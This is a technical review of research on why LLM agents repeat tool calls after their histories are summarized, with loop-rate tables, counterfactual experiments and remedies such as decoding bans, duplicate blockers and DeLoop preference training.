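Clearing old turns saves space but loses whatever they recorded. Many harnesses therefore have a model summarize the old turns first, and the agent continues from the summary. But in most tests so far, agents repeat themselves more after summarization, mainly because the summary doesn't clearly show what they have already tried.

### Summaries of summaries

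Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write repeated summarization as a rule for updating the context. Let $z_t$ be the context at step $t$, and let $\bar z_{t+1} = z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$ be the same context with the latest action and result appended. With a budget of $B$ tokens and a summarizer $S$, the next context is

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le B \\ S(\bar z_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

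When an agent's history is summarized a second time, the new summary covers the first summary and the turns since then, not the original transcript. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information a summary discards does not reach the model in later steps. The agent can get it back only from the environment, often by repeating the call that produced it.

Codex is a typical example, and *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces its prompts. The harness adds a message asking the model for a handoff summary of progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue. It then starts a new context, introduces the summary as the work of another language model, and tells the agent to "avoid duplicating work". Some harnesses also keep recent turns word for word. *RECAP* (2026) trains agents to work with summaries,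 and its harness keeps the task and the latest action with its result.

In the `session_timeout` example, a summary of the first three steps might read "Looked through the configuration; still need to find where the timeout is set." This is accurate but leaves out the exact search, its result ("no matches"), the order of the steps and how far the agent had got with `app.yaml`. An agent reading this summary would reasonably search for `session_timeout` again.

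Summaries lose some kinds of information more easily than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. In coding sessions with real users, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. A note that a command does not work is also information about what not to do, so summaries may lose it just as easily, though this study did not test that.

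### Loop rates on small budgets

In the *DeLoop* experiments, Chen and colleagues compared full and summarized histories on the same 300 CodeGym tasks. Once the history exceeded a token budget, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the agent's own model summarized the rest, using a prompt that asked for exact values, results and executed actions. The share of Qwen3-8B's runs with at least one loop still rose from 29.0% with the full history to 51.0% with a budget of 8,192 tokens, 57.3% with 4,096 and 64.7% with 2,048.

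The next table shows the percentage of runs with a loop for each of seven models. The budget was 4,096 tokens for the Qwen and Llama models and 1,400 for the Gemini models, whose runs were shorter.

| Model | Full history | Summarized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 |
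| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 34.3 |

Chen and colleagues also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro looped 2.9 times as often with summarized history, but this overstates the effect. The figure compares the looping rate in all full-history runs (21.3%) with the rate in only those summarized runs that were long enough to trigger a summary (61.9%), and long runs loop more often anyway. On the tasks in that second group, the full-history rate was 33.1%, so the increase was 1.9-fold. Over all 300 tasks, it was 1.6-fold.

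Qwen3-8B looped more with summarization even at the same steps, so longer runs don't explain the increase. In the first five steps, when there was little to summarize, 4.1% of its actions were loops with summarization and 2.3% without. In the next five, the figures were 22.3% and 6.8%. Over whole runs, summarization raised the share of actions that were exact loops from 6.6% to 24.8% and lowered the share of near-duplicates from 46.7% to 34.3%. Re-derivation under greedy decoding should produce this pattern.

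These budgets are very small. A full-history run of Qwen3-8B contained about 24,000 tokens, which would fit in the context window of many current models. Harnesses usually summarize only when 90–95% of the window is full. The agent in these tests lost the exact record of a call within a few steps, whereas a coding agent with a million-token window might keep it for hours.

### Removing a single record

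Chen and colleagues tested whether the missing records caused the loops. They took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's runs, all after a summary, and built two versions of each history that differed only in whether they included the latest completed call and its result. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it, so the missing record must have caused the increase.

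A second experiment varied how the harness recorded the call, at 150 points where the agent had looped.

| Record of the earlier call | Samples that repeated it |
|---|---|
| Word for word, with its result | 15.3% |
| One-line note of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same note inside the summary | 16.5% |
| Only the value it returned | 18.9% |
| No record | 43.3% |

The wording hardly mattered as long as the context included the call's result. The agent repeated a call slightly more often when the context contained only the returned value. If it had been copying the old call, it should have repeated it less often, so copying explains few of these repeats. Gumaan found the opposite with planted mistakes, but Qwen3-8B had chosen these calls itself.

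In a related test at another 150 points, Chen and colleagues went back to the moment before the agent first made the call. The agent made the call in 73.7% of samples. With an added note that it had proposed the call but not run it, it did so in 73.9%, so mentioning the call did not make it more likely. When the note also gave the result, the rate fell to 29.0%.

The same test shows that a record loses some of its influence even if it stays in the context. With the whole history present, the agent repeated the call in 4.9% of samples right after running it and in 16.5% at the later point where it had looped. Removing the record at that later point raised the rate to 53.3%. A summary therefore removes information that the agent was already using less as its context grew.

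### Why a list of past actions is not enough

A summary that lists past actions does not prevent most of the added loops, although it should if a one-line note works as well as the original record. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when its summaries included an explicit record of actions, compared with 57.3% with the standard summary. The highest rate came from a ledger of the actions the agent had tried, though its difference from the standard summary could be due to chance.

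Part of the explanation is that a run offers many opportunities to loop. If an agent has a 5% chance of repeating an earlier call at each of 15 steps, 54% of its runs will contain a loop, so a record that works well at one decision can still fail somewhere in most runs. The model also writes these lists itself, so they may leave out calls or misreport their results, whereas the researchers supplied an accurate note in the one-decision test.

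Methods that keep more of the original text did better, but none matched the full history. A harness that retrieved old records had a loop rate of 42.7%. Clearing older rounds to cut the history from twelve rounds to six gave a loop rate of 37.0%, even though only 44% of runs were long enough to trigger it. Wan and colleagues found that clearing raised scores and that adding a summary didn't raise them further. Here, clearing increased repetition and slightly lowered success, from 31.7% to 28.3%, so their result does not hold for every set of tasks.

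In 25.2% of summarized runs, the agent repeated a call whose full text was still in its context. The rate in full-history runs was similar, at 29.0%. In another 32.1% of summarized runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarized. Chen and colleagues conclude that the added loops come from the summarized calls. That is probably right, but one kind of repeat can lead to the other. Once an agent repeats a summarized call, the new copy enters its context, and the next repeat counts as a repeat of a visible call. Some of the runs in the 25.2% may therefore have started looping on a summarized call.

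Some of these repeats are correct. The loop rate also counts calls whose earlier result is no longer in the context. When a summary omits a value the agent still needs, the agent is right to look it up again, though the omission adds a step.

### Agents that lose their place

Min and colleagues tested agents in AppWorld, where the simulated apps keep their data, so an agent can usually look up a lost detail again, such as a contact or a payment. With the model MiniMax-M3, deleting the oldest turns worked as well as summarizing them at budgets of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarizing was better only at the smallest budget, below 4,000 tokens, where agents solved 72.8% of tasks, compared with 42.2% with deletion. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history.

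The researchers suggest that an agent also needs to know where it is in the task, and that recent turns show this better than a summary does. To test this, they went back to the last decision before a run ended and sampled ten possible next actions from each version of the context. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, 66.6% when it had the full history and 77.2% when it had only the recent turns. With a summary, it more often kept working when it should have stopped.

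Another experiment measured how much summarizing the newest turns changes the agent's next action. Min and colleagues sampled 24 next actions from each of four contexts: the full history; the previous summary followed by the new turns word for word; an updated summary that included the new turns; and the previous summary without them. They then compared the distribution of actions in each shortened context, $q$, with the distribution under the full history, $p$, using the total variation distance

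$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

with a correction for sampling noise. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no action in common.

| Context | Distance from full history |
|---|---|
| Previous summary and new turns word for word | 0.149 |
| Updated summary | 0.233 |
| Previous summary without the new turns | 0.289 |

Leaving out the new turns increased the distance by 0.140, and summarizing them increased it by 0.084, so the summary lost about 60% of the effect that the new turns had on the agent's next action. A different action is not necessarily worse. Min and colleagues don't fully separate the possible causes. The summary may omit a fact or misstate the agent's progress, or the agent may fail to use what the summary contains.

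They also restored the apps to the same state at 590 points where the harness had summarized the history, and ran the agent for up to five actions with either the raw new turns or the updated summary. With the summary, the first action produced 0.108 more errors per run. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 0.031 at the first action, but by more from the second action on. The agent seems to have tried an action that needed information it no longer had, received an error, and then looked the information up again.

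### The effect of one summary at a time

A run may contain several summaries, and its final result doesn't show which of them caused trouble. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each summary separately. The harness saves the state of the environment at each summary and continues from there twice, once with the summary and once without it, writing no further summaries in either continuation. The difference in success rate measures the harm of that summary, and the difference in length measures the extra work. Min, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected harm, added up over all the summaries in a run, equals the expected loss compared with never summarizing.

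They applied this method to 197 summaries from AppWorld runs, with nine continuations of each kind. Of the summaries, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps, and only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than 0.5. Most summaries therefore made a little extra work for the agent, and a few did serious damage. The evidence for extra work is weaker in two other environments, where only about half of the summaries lengthened the run.

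Summaries also made results less consistent. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 168 AppWorld test tasks, each attempted three times, with a budget of 4,096 tokens.

| History | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 84.1% | 78.6% | 12.1 |
| Summarized, standard prompt | 78.6% | 68.5% | 17.0 |
| Summarized, adapted prompt | 84.7% | 79.8% | 16.6 |

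With the standard prompt, the share of tasks the agent solved on every attempt fell almost twice as much as its average success rate, so whether it recovered from a summary depended partly on chance. Nearly all the extra steps came from medium and hard tasks, and the average for hard tasks rose from 14.4 to 24.4 steps.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the adapted prompt itself by studying the most harmful summaries and revising the instructions for each part of the summary. This restored the success rate but removed hardly any of the extra steps, so better summaries evidently helped the agent recover without reducing the work recovery took. The study did not count how many of the extra steps were repeats, but the earlier experiment makes it likely that some were.

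### Summaries in larger contexts

Salle and colleagues tested more realistic budgets by having coding agents summarize their histories at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The agents reproduced machine-learning papers, rebuilt programs or trained small models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold, even though the GPT models summarized 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one of the benchmarks fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with more summaries.

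Their explanation is that these agents save their work in files and can reread it after a summary. But the scores do not show how often the agents repeated themselves, because an agent with hours to finish a task can redo a fair amount of work without losing points.

Repeated work is more likely to make an agent fail when its steps are strictly limited. In *CompAct-Bench*, a separate project from *DeLoop*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped one of its successful runs partway, had one of twelve recent models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with no more actions than the original run had needed. On average, the agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it solved 68.5%. The limit may account for part of the drop, because a run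 that needed one more action than the original counted as a failure.

When the harness summarized later, the agent solved fewer web-search tasks but more programming tasks. After a summary a quarter of the way through, it solved 52.9% of web-search tasks and 64.0% of programming tasks. After a summary three quarters of the way through, it solved 34.6% and 86.1%, respectively. The agent's earlier edits remain in the code, but its search findings exist only in the context. Continuing from the three-quarter point with no summary or history, the agent still solved 71.9% of the programming tasks, because it could work from the edited code.

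Among the failed runs, those whose summary left out something critical were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat completed work. The difference was 13.8 points for runs whose summary did not accurately track progress. These are only associations, since harder tasks may produce both worse summaries and more repeated work, but they agree with the experiment in which removing one record made repeats much more common.

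### A model that kept calling tools

A long history can also prevent a model from writing a summary at all. Denis Domanskii, an engineer at the software company JetBrains, described a case in 2025 in *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction*. His agent had been working on a bug in a mathematics library. After about 100 messages, nearly all of them tool calls and results, the harness asked the model to extract the key facts. The model replied with another tool call. It still did so when Domanskii gave it an empty list of tools and when he moved the request into the system prompt. In one attempt, it put the summary inside a call that would have written it to a file.

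Domanskii concluded that the model was treating the history as a hundred examples of how to reply. He joined all the messages into one long text, with plain-text labels around each call and result, and sent it as a single message. The model immediately wrote a summary. The words of the old calls were still in the context, so removing the turn structure must have made the difference. This supports the idea that models imitate the form of their own past turns, although it is a single case with one unnamed model. *RECAP* relies on an instruction not to call any tools while summarizing, the kind of remedy that did not work for Domanskii.

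With the summary fixed, the agent continued but explored the project from the beginning again. Domanskii solved this by presenting the summary as the agent's own account of its progress, followed by a user message asking it to continue. Codex presents its summary as another model's work. Domanskii's result suggests that Codex's framing could encourage an agent to start over, but he did not compare the two framings systematically.

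Both causes of repetition appear in this case. The agent made extra tool calls because it was imitating its earlier turns, and removing those turns stopped the extra calls. It explored again, although it had the facts, because it did not know where it was in the task. Removing the turns probably caused that problem.

### Fewer copied repeats, more re-derived ones

These findings fit together if an old record has two opposite effects. Suppose that the current situation alone gives a call log-odds of $s$, that the text of the earlier call adds $c$ through copying, and that evidence of its result subtracts $f$. This is a simplification, but it makes the comparison clear:

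| What the context contains | Log-odds of repeating the call |
|---|---|
| The call and its result, word for word | $s + c - f$ |
| A description that keeps the result | $s - f$ |
| A vague summary | $s$ |

A vague summary makes a repeat more likely if $f$ is larger than $c$, and less likely if $c$ is larger. In the 300 matched histories, removing the record raised the repeat rate from 3.3% to 48.8%, so $f$ exceeded $c$ by roughly 3.3 nats. In Gumaan's tests with planted tool calls, copying had a much stronger effect than the error message, so removing the record made a repeat less likely. Summaries should therefore prevent repeats of actions the agent would not otherwise take, and cause repeats of actions the situation still favors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two changes may have canceled out, or neither may have occurred.

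No experiment has varied budgets and summary contents together while distinguishing copied from re-derived repeats, so the following predictions are inferred from these results. With a small budget, most repeats should be re-derived, because the harness removes each record too soon for many copies to build up. With a large budget, copies have much longer to accumulate, so copied repeats should become more common toward the end of each stretch between summaries, and re-derived ones should appear mainly just after a summary. Recording whether the earlier call was still in the context when the agent repeated it, as Chen and colleagues did in *DeLoop*, would help test this at budgets of 100,000 tokens or more.

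The best summary should state what the agent tried and what the result was, without reproducing the call in a form the model can easily continue. For example, "The obvious setting name appears nowhere in the project" would be better than "looked through the configuration" or four copies of the failed search. The advantage over a word-for-word record should be largest when the agent has already made the same call several times. The results for Qwen3-8B suggest that there would be almost no advantage for a single recent call.

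Whether an agent repeats an action after a summary should also depend on whether the action changed the environment. An agent that has edited a file will still find the edit there, so it no longer needs to make it. A search that found nothing leaves the environment unchanged, and the agent can easily run it again.

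## Instructions, decoding limits and training against repetition

Deleting or summarizing old turns can remove something the agent needs. A developer can instead leave the transcript unchanged and try to change how the model responds to it, by giving the model an instruction, restricting its output or training it further.

### Telling the agent not to repeat itself

The simplest remedy to try is an instruction in the system prompt. In Gumaan's probe with planted mistakes, telling the model not to repeat a call that had already failed changed that call's log-probability by +0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. We should expect this result if the text of the call itself makes a repeat more likely, because the instruction leaves that text in the context.

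When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on the 24 office tasks, however, the same instruction raised the number it completed from ten to fourteen, a gain of 17 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 33 points, so the gain is probably real. The agent also wrote 47 tokens per run instead of 67. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 24% of failed actions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Gumaan doesn't identify why the success rate rose, but suggests that the instruction may make the model more careful in general. A developer who measured only the success rate could wrongly conclude that the instruction had stopped the looping.

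Reminders during a run did no better for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym with summarized history. Chen and colleagues had the harness remind the model whenever a detector found that it was stuck, or had the model criticize its own behavior first. Loops occurred in 58.7% of runs with reminders and 55.3% with self-criticism, compared with 57.3% with neither. This measure can miss a benefit of either method, because both act only once the agent is stuck, and a run with one loop counts as looping even if the agent then recovers. But the number of steps per task hardly changed either (14.9 and 14.6, compared with 15.0), so the agents evidently did not recover quickly.

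### Banning a failed string

Gumaan also tested a ban that makes it impossible for the model to write a failed call again. It works as follows:

1. When a call fails, the harness stores its sequence of tokens, along with a version that starts with a space, since tokenizers encode the two differently.
2. Before the model writes each new token, the software checks whether the latest tokens match a stored sequence up to its second-to-last token.
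3. If they do, the software sets the probability of the last token to zero, and the model has to continue in some other way.

Suppose the failed call is `search(query="x")`, split as before into `search`, `(`, `query`, `="`, `x` and `")`. The model can still write everything through `x`, but it can't then close the call with `")`. Banning the first token, `search`, instead would also prevent a correct search for `y`.

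The table compares this ban with the instruction on the same 24 tasks. In the last row, the harness also replaced each failed call with a description.

| Method | Exact repeats among failed actions | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Ban | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Ban and description | 7% | 4% | 33% |

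The ban clearly reduced exact repeats but had no effect on the success rate. The few remaining repeats were strings that the harness couldn't parse as calls, such as unfinished sentences.

Reducing repeats does not necessarily help the agent. In the run where it had made the failing `content=str(54.6806)` call five times, the agent with the ban made that call once, then kept writing it with an extra argument, `error=`, filled with pieces of the error message. It made no exact repeats but was as stuck as before. The ban takes effect only at the last token, when the model has already written nearly the whole call, so the model can easily avoid the ban by adding something small at the end.

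The combination with descriptions also provides evidence of re-derivation. The model still ran into the ban when the failed call no longer appeared in the transcript, though on about half as many decoding steps as with the standard transcript. In those cases it had written all but the last token of the failed call without having the call there to copy from.

### Refusing to run the call

A harness can also let the model finish a repeated call and then refuse to run it. Chen and colleagues tested a duplicate blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning instead. The loop rate fell from 57.3% to 5.7%, counting only the calls that ran.

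But the agent still proposed repeat calls in 71.3% of tasks with the blocker, compared with 69.8% without it. The number of such proposals per task fell only from 5.3 to 4.8, even though each refusal put the old result and a warning back into the context. The agent also used slightly more tokens, 24,900 per task instead of 23,900, because it still had to write each call before the harness refused it. The success rate stayed at about 25%.

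Blocking repeated calls prevents damage when a repeat would be expensive or have side effects, such as sending a second email. It can do harm when it stops a useful repeat, such as rerunning the tests after an edit.

### An early warning from entropy

A harness could act sooner if it knew that a loop was coming. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for warning signs in the entropy of an agent's actions, which measures how unpredictable they are. For a set of options with probabilities $p_i$, entropy is

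$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Action entropy is 0.69 nats when two options are equally likely, but only 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 0.99. Researchers calculated it from the log-probabilities of the tokens and found that it drifted downward tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to loop.

To detect the decline during a run, they use the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a sliding window of recent actions with a baseline from runs that did not loop. The test pairs each recent value with each baseline value and counts the pairs in which the recent value is lower. Suppose the recent entropies are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the baseline values are 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1. The recent value is lower in 11 of the 12 pairs, compared with about six if there were no difference. A result at least this extreme in that direction would occur by chance 5.7% of the time, and a longer window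 would give a clearer answer. Because the test uses only the order of the values, a single extreme value has little influence.

The researchers then tried two ways to intervene. Adaptive temperature makes the agent's actions more varied, and summarization rewrites the history.

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
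| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Both interventions reduced looping, but most loops remained. Adaptive temperature prevented more of them, while summarization was better at preserving accuracy in strong models.

Summarization helped here but made agents loop more in most of the CodeGym tests, which may be because the histories contained different things. An agent whose actions have been growing more predictable for a hundred turns has probably filled its context with similar actions, so a summary removes many examples it might copy. On CodeGym, the harness summarized after a few steps, when there was little to copy and the agent still needed the results. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

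Raising the temperature for a whole run does not reliably reduce looping. When Chen and colleagues switched from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.7, the loop rate on CodeGym rose from 57.3% to 63.3%. A repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of every token that has already appeared, raised it to 65.7%. The agents also took about two more steps per task, which gave them more chances to loop, and their success rate rose by about 4 percentage points. Each setting had only one run over the 300 tasks, so the small differences may be due to chance. But neither setting produced the large drop we would expect if greedy decoding were the main cause of these loops.

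### Training against repeated sentences

Changing the model itself is an older idea. After measuring self-reinforcement in plain sentences, Xu and colleagues developed a training method called DITTO to reverse it. They took a sentence from the training text, repeated it until it filled the model's context, and trained the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. In the notation used earlier, where $p_{n,l}$ is the probability of token $l$ in copy $n$, the loss for each token is

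$$-\ln\big(1 - |p_{n,l} - \lambda\, p_{n-1,l}|\big)$$

The training loss is smallest when a token's probability is exactly $\lambda$ times its value in the previous copy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a token with a probability of 0.8 in one copy should have 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the training updates used ordinary text so that the model would still repeat names and set phrases where appropriate.

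DITTO cut the share of repeated sentences under greedy decoding from 14.5% to 2.9% and made the model slightly better at predicting real text. When the researchers planted repeated sentences again, the probabilities of those sentences fell with each copy. An earlier method, unlikelihood training, trains a model to avoid tokens it has already used. One version of it lowered the share of repeated sentences further, to 0.05%, but the probabilities of planted sentences still rose as copies accumulated, so a model can repeat itself less without losing the underlying tendency.

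DITTO can't simply be applied to tool calls, because its training text has nothing between the copies. An agent has to tell from the result between calls whether another call is worthwhile.

### One preference pair, step by step

*DeLoop*, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, gets this information from the agent's own runs. It looks for a looping action and for the first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call. Together they form a preference pair. In the example with the grid of servers, where the agent repeated a search before marking the server it had found, the pair consists of three parts:

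- the history $x$ just before the looping search;
- the rejected action $y^-$, `FindUnvisitedOnlineServer(start_row=3, start_col=0)`;
- the preferred action $y^+$, `MarkVisited(row=3, col=0)`.

The training doesn't require judging whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs used to train Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

The training method is direct preference optimization. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original, the loss is

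$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the model's preference affects the loss. Before training, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred action gains probability *relative to* the rejected one.

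In a logged training run, the average log-probability of the rejected (looping) actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6, a drop of 92.0 nats. The average for the preferred (recovery) actions also fell, from −44.0 to −51.1, a drop of 7.1 nats. The bracket is −7.1 + 92.0 = 84.9. With $\beta = 0.05$, the argument of $\sigma$ is about 4.2, and the loss for such a pair is about 0.014. Training reduced the loss entirely by making the looping actions far less likely.

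The choice of preferred action still matters a great deal, as several variations on the training show.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Loop rate on CodeGym |
|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| Imitate the recovery, without a rejected action | 37.7% |
| Prefer a random action from the history to the loop | 41.9% |
| Prefer the recovery from another pair to the loop | 36.1% |
| Penalize each looping action in reinforcement learning | 15.0% |
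| Prefer the agent's own recovery to the loop | 6.1% |

In a separate control, training on random pairs of actions from the agent's runs slightly raised the loop rate, so the reduction doesn't come from preference training alone.

### Fewer loops and shorter runs

In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues trained each model on pairs from its own runs, which reduced looping in every model. The table gives results with summarized history.

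| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, the success rate hardly changed. At 14 and 32 billion, it rose by about 7 percentage points, recovering most of the roughly 9 points these models had lost through summarization. A plausible reason is that the larger models could make better use of the steps they saved. *DeLoop* also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 46.3% to 51.3% when the model had its full history.

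The drop in steps raises a concern, because an agent can avoid loops by doing less. Chen and colleagues put this as a simple bound. Suppose that every action after a summary has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a loop, because the agent can't tell what it has already done. An agent that takes $W$ such actions then loops at least $\delta W$ times on average. To keep the average number of loops at or below $\varepsilon$, it needs

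$$W \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the agent may loop at most once every two tasks, it can take at most five of these actions per task unless it gets better at recognizing repeats. Training with a higher learning rate did produce an agent that did almost nothing. It looped in 0.7% of runs, but it took 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3% of tasks.

The standard version of *DeLoop* did better than that. Loops fell from 22.3% to 4.1% of actions at steps 5 to 9 of a run (counting from zero), so shorter runs don't explain the whole reduction. Stopping early also seems to have done little harm. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent averaged four steps or fewer, it solved the task in 30.1% of runs, exactly the same share as the untrained agent, and took an average of 2.7 steps instead of 13.0.

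However, the trained agent avoided many loops by answering early rather than by recovering. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the context at 250 points where an agent had looped and logged the model's next action. The trained model chose the looping action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, and submitted a final answer in 24.0%, up from 3.6%. It chose the recorded recovery no more often than before. The early answers are an improvement only if further work would not have helped.

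Training also made the model less likely to repeat calls when repeating them was reasonable. When an earlier call had returned something different, so that trying again made sense, the trained agent did so in 36.1% of samples, compared with 51.7% for the untrained one. The note that the agent had proposed a call but *not* run it made no difference to the untrained model, but it lowered the trained model's rate of making the call from 61.4% to 41.0%. The trained model seems to have learned partly to avoid calls that its context mentions, whether or not they have been run, rather than to recognize which work is finished.

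### Where the training carries over

A version called DeLoop-Mix adds 4,635 pairs from household tasks and terminal work. On CodeGym, Qwen3-8B trained this way looped in 10.1% of runs and solved 30.3% of tasks, more than with *DeLoop* alone. Trained on only the added pairs, it solved 31.3% but still looped in 55.3% of runs. As with Gumaan's instruction, success can rise while looping stays almost the same.

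The results in other environments varied widely. Each has its own rule for counting loops, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Loop rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% → 27.6% | 37.3% → 38.1% |
| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% → 73.5% | 43.9% → 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% → 40.9% | 7.0% → 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% → 83.5% | 3.5% → 1.5% |

In ScienceWorld, the trained agent still looped in 83.5% of runs and solved almost no tasks. The untrained model could hardly do these tasks either, which suggests a limit to this kind of training. Teaching an agent to avoid a call doesn't teach it what to do instead, and an agent that can't find a better action is likely to repeat an earlier one.

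The training worked better in web research. On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, DeLoop-Mix lowered the loop rate from 22.4% to 1.2% with no loss of accuracy, although none of its training pairs came from web research. Training on CodeGym pairs alone lowered it to 6.4%, so the model learned something about repetition in general, not only about CodeGym's tools.

### Preferring the action chosen with less history

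Wan and colleagues use the same loss with different pairs that don't require a loop. In Context Preference Learning, the model chooses an action twice in the same situation, once with as much history as possible and once with only the latest six rounds. If the actions differ, the researchers mark the one chosen with the short history as preferred, because they expect it to contain less imitation of earlier turns.

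For example, an agent in a maze may have moved left and right for thirty turns. With all thirty turns in its context, it chooses "left" again, but with only six it chooses "up". Training then makes "up" more likely relative to "left", using the short history as the context for both. To collect more such situations, the harness carries out the action chosen with the long history, which keeps the agent in the kind of poor run the model should learn to escape.

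The researchers collected 1,000 pairs from each of their eight environments and adjusted 0.4% of the model's parameters. The table shows average scores before and after training.

| History during the test | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 → 59.0 | 48.3 → 47.9 |
| Six-turn window | 64.9 → 67.4 | 58.6 → 58.7 |
| Periodic clearing | 68.9 → 72.5 | 59.2 → 59.8 |
| Clearing plus summary | 68.8 → 70.8 | 57.9 → 58.3 |

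Qwen3-8B improved with every kind of history, but Llama-3.1-8B barely changed. Attention to matching positions in earlier responses fell more than attention to earlier responses overall, which we would expect if training weakened imitation in particular. However, Wan and colleagues didn't count repeated calls, and they trained and tested in the same eight environments, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less looping.

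The method also assumes that the action chosen with less history is better, but sometimes the longer history contains the reason not to do something. An agent that remembers searching a cupboard fifteen turns ago will look elsewhere, while one with only six rounds of history may search it again. That pair would teach the model to prefer searching the cupboard again. The researchers' comparison of different pairs suggests that this hurts performance. Training the model to prefer actions chosen with one round of history over those chosen with six gave a score of 70.3, while training it to prefer six rounds over the longest history available gave 72.5.

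### Practicing with mistakes in the context

Nam and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train models to recover from mistakes in their context. They give the model a question with a known answer, along with invented wrong answers presented as its own or as the user's suggestion, and reward it if it still answers correctly.

They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions without the planted mistakes. In tests with wrong answers in the context, accuracy after the new training was on average 43% higher, in relative terms, than after ordinary training when the mistakes appeared as the model's own, and 60% higher when they came from the user. The next table gives average accuracy in percent after three planted mistakes in the assistant's turns, with ordinary training on the left of each arrow and the new training on the right.

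| Model | Logical reasoning | Social reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.8 → 46.4 | 24.8 → 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.5 → 42.8 | 46.3 → 62.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 → 58.4 | 47.3 → 65.2 |

The gains are large in social reasoning, but in logical reasoning they are large only for the weakest model. Ordinary training left Qwen3-4B about as vulnerable as before, so rewarding correct answers does not always protect a model from mistakes in its context. This makes it less certain that reinforcement learning alone explains why thinking models resisted their old errors in the running-sum task.

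Some of the improvement may come from a shortcut, in which the model rules out the planted answer and guesses among the others. On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2-2B scored 4.0% after ordinary training, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been copying the planted answers. After training with mistakes, it scored 33.8%, about what the shortcut would give. For an agent, this shortcut would help after a permanent error but hurt after a temporary one, when it should try again.

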